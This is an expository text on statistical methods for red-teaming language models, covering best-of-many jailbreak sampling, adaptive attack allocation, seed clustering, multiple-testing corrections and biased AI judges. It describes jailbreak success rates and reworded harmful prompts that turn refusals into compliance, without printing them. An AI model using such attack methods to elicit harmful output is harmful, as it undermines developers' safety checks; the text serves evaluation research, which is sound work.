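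Published comparisons of attack methods have given some methods more attempts than others. In one, a method succeeded on 89% of goals and a rival on 31%, but Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first could choose the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the second got one. If each response independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is about 98%.

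They also reran part of the study, drawing 49 responses to each prompt at each sampling setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly every setting. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose as the sampling became more random, because more prompts had a small chance of success instead of almost none. In another test, they gave one model the 160 published prompts, unaltered, 50 times each, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

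An evaluator who compares the new model with the old one within each category can give hate more tries than privacy, as long as both models get the same number in each category. Ranking hate against privacy requires equal tries in both. If the null hypothesis is that a category is below a limit, the evaluator needs to specify the number of tries in that limit, since "5% of goals in one try" and "5% of goals in 100 tries" are very different standards.

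### Returning to whatever worked

Red teams seldom spread their effort evenly, because they find more failures by returning to categories that have already produced some. CART, an automated red-teaming system (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), does this with a formula. It first tests each of 12 risk categories once. It then draws a random number for each category from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, where f is the number of failures in n attempts, and tests the category with the highest draw. If only one category produces a failure in the first round, it has a 43% chance of being tested next, and each of the others has about a 5% chance. The attacking model also receives recent attempts in the chosen category and the judge's reasons, so its later attacks there may be better as well as more frequent.

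Zhang and colleagues found more failures this way than by replaying fixed prompts, for every model with a baseline. They warn that the results don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment.

The bias can go in either direction. Suppose attackers make ten attempts in a category with a true rate of 10%, and make ten more only if at least one succeeds. The observed rate averages 8.3%, because the attackers stop if all ten attempts fail but average any early successes with ten more attempts. If they also learn from their successes, later attempts are more likely to work, and the observed rate depends partly on how long they practiced.

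E-values built as running bets can handle both problems. Each bet only has to be fair given everything that happened before it, so attackers can use earlier results to choose the next category and write the next prompt. But the null hypothesis is then that no attempt had more than the permitted chance of success, whatever the attackers had learned. Rejecting it shows that the attackers found some way to exceed the limit, which may be all a developer needs to know. To show that the category's average rate exceeds the limit on a wider population of prompts, the evaluator needs a new run with prompts sampled from that population.

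A comparison of two models is more likely to mislead when the attackers have practiced on only one. Suppose the old and new models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, independently of each other. Attackers write 1,000 prompts, keep the 100 that make the new model fail, and replay those on the old model, which fails on about ten. McNemar's test would then count about 90 prompts on which only the new model fails and none on which only the old model fails, although the models are equally safe. The evaluator should either use prompts written before anyone saw either model's answers or give the attackers the same budget against each model.

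OpenAI's benchmark may have the opposite bias, because OpenAI built it around cases that its existing models handled badly. If GPT-5.3 Instant was one of those models, the test was unusually hard for it, and the declines in its successor's scores are more worrying than the stars suggest.

### When stopping early is harmless

An evaluator can safely stop a run early with either e-values or p-values. With p-values, an evaluator who plans five looks at the data can use a 1% threshold at each look, because five false-positive chances of at most 1% add up to at most 5%.

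The evaluator can also decide beforehand to stop at the third harmful output. Suppose the limit is 5% and the third harmful output comes on attempt 15. The ordinary one-sided p-value is the chance of three or more harmful outputs in 15 attempts, which is 0.036. The chance of reaching the third harmful output within 15 attempts is the same, so the p-value is still valid. But the observed rate of 3/15, or 20%, is biased upward because the run always ends on a harmful output. Dropping the final attempt from both counts gives an unbiased estimate of 2/14, or 14%.

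### Attempts that share a seed prompt

Variations on one seed prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so an ordinary test that counts each of them separately overstates the evidence.

*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation measuring how much clustering affects the standard error of a model's average score. With 250 clusters of related questions, the correct standard error was about 1.4, 1.6 or 2.1 times the naive one, depending on the size of the clusters and how similar the questions within them were. The table uses the normal approximation to show how these ratios would affect one-sided tests. The last column assumes eight independent categories and a Bonferroni correction.

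| Correct ÷ naive standard error | False alarms, one test at 5% | Any false alarm, eight corrected tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1.4 | 12% | 26% |
| 1.6 | 15% | 39% |
| 2.1 | 22% | 63% |

The correction makes the problem worse because it relies on very small p-values, which are the ones that a wrong standard error distorts most.

A simple fix is to treat each seed as one observation. In the first McNemar example, 12 prompts flipped for the worse and three for the better, giving a p-value of 0.035. If those 15 prompts were three variations on each of five seeds, with four seeds worse and one better, the test would have only five observations. If each seed were equally likely to get worse or better, the chance of a split at least as uneven as four to one would be 12/32, or 0.375. Even if all five seeds had got worse, the p-value would have been 0.0625. A report should therefore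 give the number of seeds as well as the number of attempts.

### Categories that share prompts

Clustering within a category makes that category's p-value wrong. Categories can also depend on each other, for example when one prompt counts toward both hate and extremism, or when a single change in training affects several categories. This dependence does not invalidate the individual p-values, but it can affect the tests that combine them.

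Positive dependence between tests can make the family-wise error rate of uncorrected testing lower than it would be if the tests were independent. Mandujano Reyes also simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions and compared them with six pairwise tests at the 5% level. The family-wise error rate was 19.2%, compared with 26.5% for six independent tests. A Bonferroni correction reduced it to 4.2%. The simulation compared models instead of harm categories, so the 19.2% figure can't be applied to a red-team report.

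The Simes test is valid for independent p-values and for one-sided p-values from roughly normal test statistics with no negative correlations. Shared prompts usually produce positive correlations, so Simes is a reasonable choice when each category has plenty of data. Negative correlations can arise if a grader must file each harmful output under only one category, since an output counted as hate then can't count as extremism. In the worst case, which is contrived, the error rate of a Simes test on k categories is 5% × (1 + ½ + … + 1/k), or 13.6% for eight categories. If two p-values always add up to one, which is about as negative as dependence can get, the error rate is exactly 5%.

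Bonferroni local tests, and so Holm's method, need no assumption about dependence, so they are safer when a grader has to choose between categories or when nobody can explain how the categories are related. However, they have lower power, especially for statements about groups. *Large-scale simultaneous inference under dependence* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measures the penalty for choosing a group after seeing the results as the ratio of the group's adjusted p-value to its original one. For Bonferroni tests with strong evidence, this ratio is the number of categories divided by the size of the group. With eight categories, choosing one therefore multiplies its p-value by eight, while choosing a group of four doubles the group's p-value.

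Tian and colleagues also proved that if one-sided p-values come from normal test statistics, with any correlations, the plain average of k of them behaves like a p-value for thresholds up to 1/(2k). With ten categories or fewer, an evaluator can average the p-values in each combination and reject at 5%. But this method detects worsening only when nearly every category has got worse. In the earlier four-category example, extremism's p-value of 0.40 raises the overall average to 0.117, so closed testing would report nothing.

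Permutation tests use the data to estimate the dependence instead of assuming the worst case. For each seed, the evaluator flips a coin to decide whether to swap the old and new models' verdicts on all attempts from that seed, in every category that counts them. The evaluator then recalculates the evidence for each combination of categories and repeats the process several hundred times. If the observed evidence for a combination is larger than 95% of the shuffled values, its local test rejects. Each shuffle keeps attempts with shared prompts and seeds together, so the comparison preserves the effects of that sharing.

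Vesely, Finos and Goeman (2021), in *Permutation-Based True Discovery Guarantee by Sum Tests*, developed a fast way to run closed testing with permutation tests that add up evidence across hypotheses, and found that about 200 shuffles are generally enough at the 5% level. The tests require that, for categories whose null hypotheses are true, swapping the models wouldn't change the joint distribution of the results. Vesely and colleagues say that users must justify this assumption in each application. Equal average safety isn't enough, because if the new model fails badly on a few seeds and does slightly better on many others, the averages may match while the swapped data look quite different. When an evaluator can't rule that out, Holm's method with one p-value per category is safer, though those p-values still have to account for the seeds.

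### Intervals from a few dozen attempts

Expert attackers may make only 20 or 30 attempts in a category, and many standard intervals are unreliable with so few attempts. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 items to choose the default methods for the software package evalstats. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals for a pass rate contained the true rate.

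| Items | Bootstrap interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 96% |
| 50 | 88% | 95% |
| 100 | 91% | 95% |

The bootstrap does badly because it can only resample what the evaluator has already seen. If the true rate of harmful output is 2%, there is a 74% chance that 15 attempts produce none. Every resample then contains none either, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval includes every true rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, and for 15 attempts with no harmful output it runs from 0% to about 20%.

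When several intervals must all contain their true values at once, Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction, which raises the confidence level of each of the k intervals from 95% to 0.95^(1/k). With eight categories, each interval needs a level of about 99.4%, and the upper limit for 15 clean attempts rises to 33%. In simulations of differences between models, the corrected intervals contained all the true values at least 95% of the time on average for every type of data and sample size, though the rate was 89.7% in the worst single setting.

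A comparison of eight prompts on real data shows that 20 items can support few conclusions. At least one of the 28 pairwise bootstrap intervals missed the true difference about 90% of the time, even after a Šidák correction. With the method Arawjo recommends for paired pass/fail data, at least one of its intervals missed only 0.6% of the time, but the method ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 items, it ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of samples.

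For p-values, Arawjo prefers the Romano–Wolf resampling method when there are at least 30 items, unless a group has fewer than five examples of its rarer outcome. Red-team categories will often have fewer than five because harmful outputs are rare. The recommended fallback is Shaffer's procedure, which gains power from logical links between pairwise comparisons. Separate harm categories have no such links, so the procedure reduces to Holm's method.

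### When people check the judge

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, automatically reworded 97 harmful prompts and sent 1,836 variations to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They looked for cases where a model refused the original prompt but complied with a variation. Three AI judges, voting by majority, flagged 312 possible cases. Three researchers reviewed all of them and confirmed only 19, or 6.1%.

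In 159 of the 312 cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, so complying was fine. The 94% figure is therefore not the judges' error rate. A random sample of variations would not have revealed the problem, because faulty test items collect among the apparent failures. In such a sample, 89% of the variations kept their harmful intent, compared with 28% of the flagged ones.

The share that people confirmed also varied widely by category. The table adds up the published counts for both models.

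| Category | Variations tested | Flagged by judges | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and bias | 1,225 | 209 (17.1%) | 5 (0.4%) |
| Harmful and violent content | 1,244 | 43 (3.5%) | 13 (1.0%) |
| Mental health and self-harm | 948 | 60 (6.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |

The judges found fairness by far the worst category and violence the best, but the human reviewers found violence the worst. The differences in the flagged column are far too large to be due to chance, so they would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing.

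Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of harm. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition, while 23 gave none. They also applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses from two models. A human annotator found harmful output in 4.2% of one model's responses and 5.0% of the other's, a difference that could easily be chance. One automated evaluator put the rates at 4.4% and 1.9%. Another put them at 3.5% and 7.7%, a difference that was statistically significant after Holm's correction.

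Both evaluators made most of their errors on particular kinds of harm. The first missed 16 of the second model's 26 harmful responses, and 14 of those 16 were misinformation. The other evaluator wrongly flagged 34 of the same model's responses. Nearly all were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons. This evaluator was given each response without the request, and the mention of bombs seems to have triggered the flags. The human labels come from one person and are open to dispute, but few people would call a refusal a successful attack.

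### A false alarm that no correction removes

A judge's accuracy has two parts. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful outputs it flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless outputs it flags by mistake. If the true rate of harmful output is r, the judge will on average report

TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each produce harmful output half the time. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but it flags 60% of one model's outputs as harmful and 46% of the other's because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a comparison is fair.

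Now suppose a model has a true rate of 3% in all eight harm categories, below a limit of 5%. The judge catches 90% of harmful outputs everywhere. It wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs in seven categories but 6% in self-harm, where the model's careful replies often repeat the user's alarming words. The reported rate averages

- 0.9 × 3% + 0.01 × 97% ≈ 3.7% in the seven other categories
- 0.9 × 3% + 0.06 × 97% ≈ 8.5% in self-harm

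With 400 attempts per category and a Bonferroni correction for eight tests, the evaluator reports any category above 7.7%. It falsely reports self-harm about 72% of the time. With 2,000 attempts, the threshold falls to 6.2% and a false report of self-harm is almost certain. The false alarm would still occur more than 99% of the time if the evaluator corrected for 1,000 slices instead of eight. Multiplicity corrections guard against chance results, but this false alarm comes from errors the judge would repeat in every new run.

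Arawjo found the same problem in real essay scores. Six AI judges graded 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed with trained human raters well enough to meet a common standard for "substantial agreement". The judges' scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed after Holm's correction. The human scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The judges had mainly overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another.

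### Correcting for the judge

An evaluator can estimate the judge's errors from a random sample of outputs that people have also labeled. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use such a sample to move the limit. If the real limit is L, the judge's reported rate at that limit should be

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L

For self-harm, the shifted limit is 0.06 + 0.84 × 0.05 = 10.2%, so a reported rate of 8.5% no longer looks excessive. Feng and colleagues designed the test to certify that a model is below a limit, but the same shifted limit also works for testing whether a model is above the original one.

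The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each category. If the evaluator averages the FPR over all eight categories, the shifted limit for self-harm is only about 6.0%, and the chance of a false alarm is still around 36%.

The test must also allow for uncertainty in the estimated error rates, which can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose people label 200 self-harm outputs and find six harmful ones. With 400 judged attempts and a correction for eight categories, the reported rate would have to reach about 16%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 12%. With only the 200 human labels, the evaluator could report an observed rate of 8.9%. Even 10,000 judged attempts wouldn't close the gap, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimated FPR. Feng and colleagues likewise found that adding the judge's verdicts to human labels helps only if the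 judge is accurate enough.

Arawjo uses a different correction, prediction-powered inference. In the simplest form, the evaluator takes the judge's average score over all outputs and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on the labeled sample. With 30 human labels per topic, this removed the false finding about the essays. Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test found a difference 5.0% of the time. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per condition, but that is too few for rare harms. At a true rate of 3%, 30 random outputs have a 40% chance of including no harmful ones, in which case the evaluator would learn nothing about which harmful outputs the judge misses.

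Claims that a category exceeds a limit can be tested with less labeling if people check every output the judge flags and count only those they confirm. If the reviewers are right, the confirmed count can't be higher than the true number of harmful outputs, so an otherwise valid test on that count stays valid even if the judge is poor. In the example, people would check about 34 self-harm outputs and 103 from the other seven categories, instead of labeling 200 in each category. They would confirm about 11 of the 34, well below the 20 expected at a 5% limit, so the test would no longer raise a false alarm.

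Harmful outputs that the judge misses still make real problems harder to detect, so this approach can't be used to certify that a category is safe. Comparisons of two models can also mislead if the judge misses more harm in one than in the other. To support either kind of claim, people have to read some of the outputs that the judge labeled harmless.
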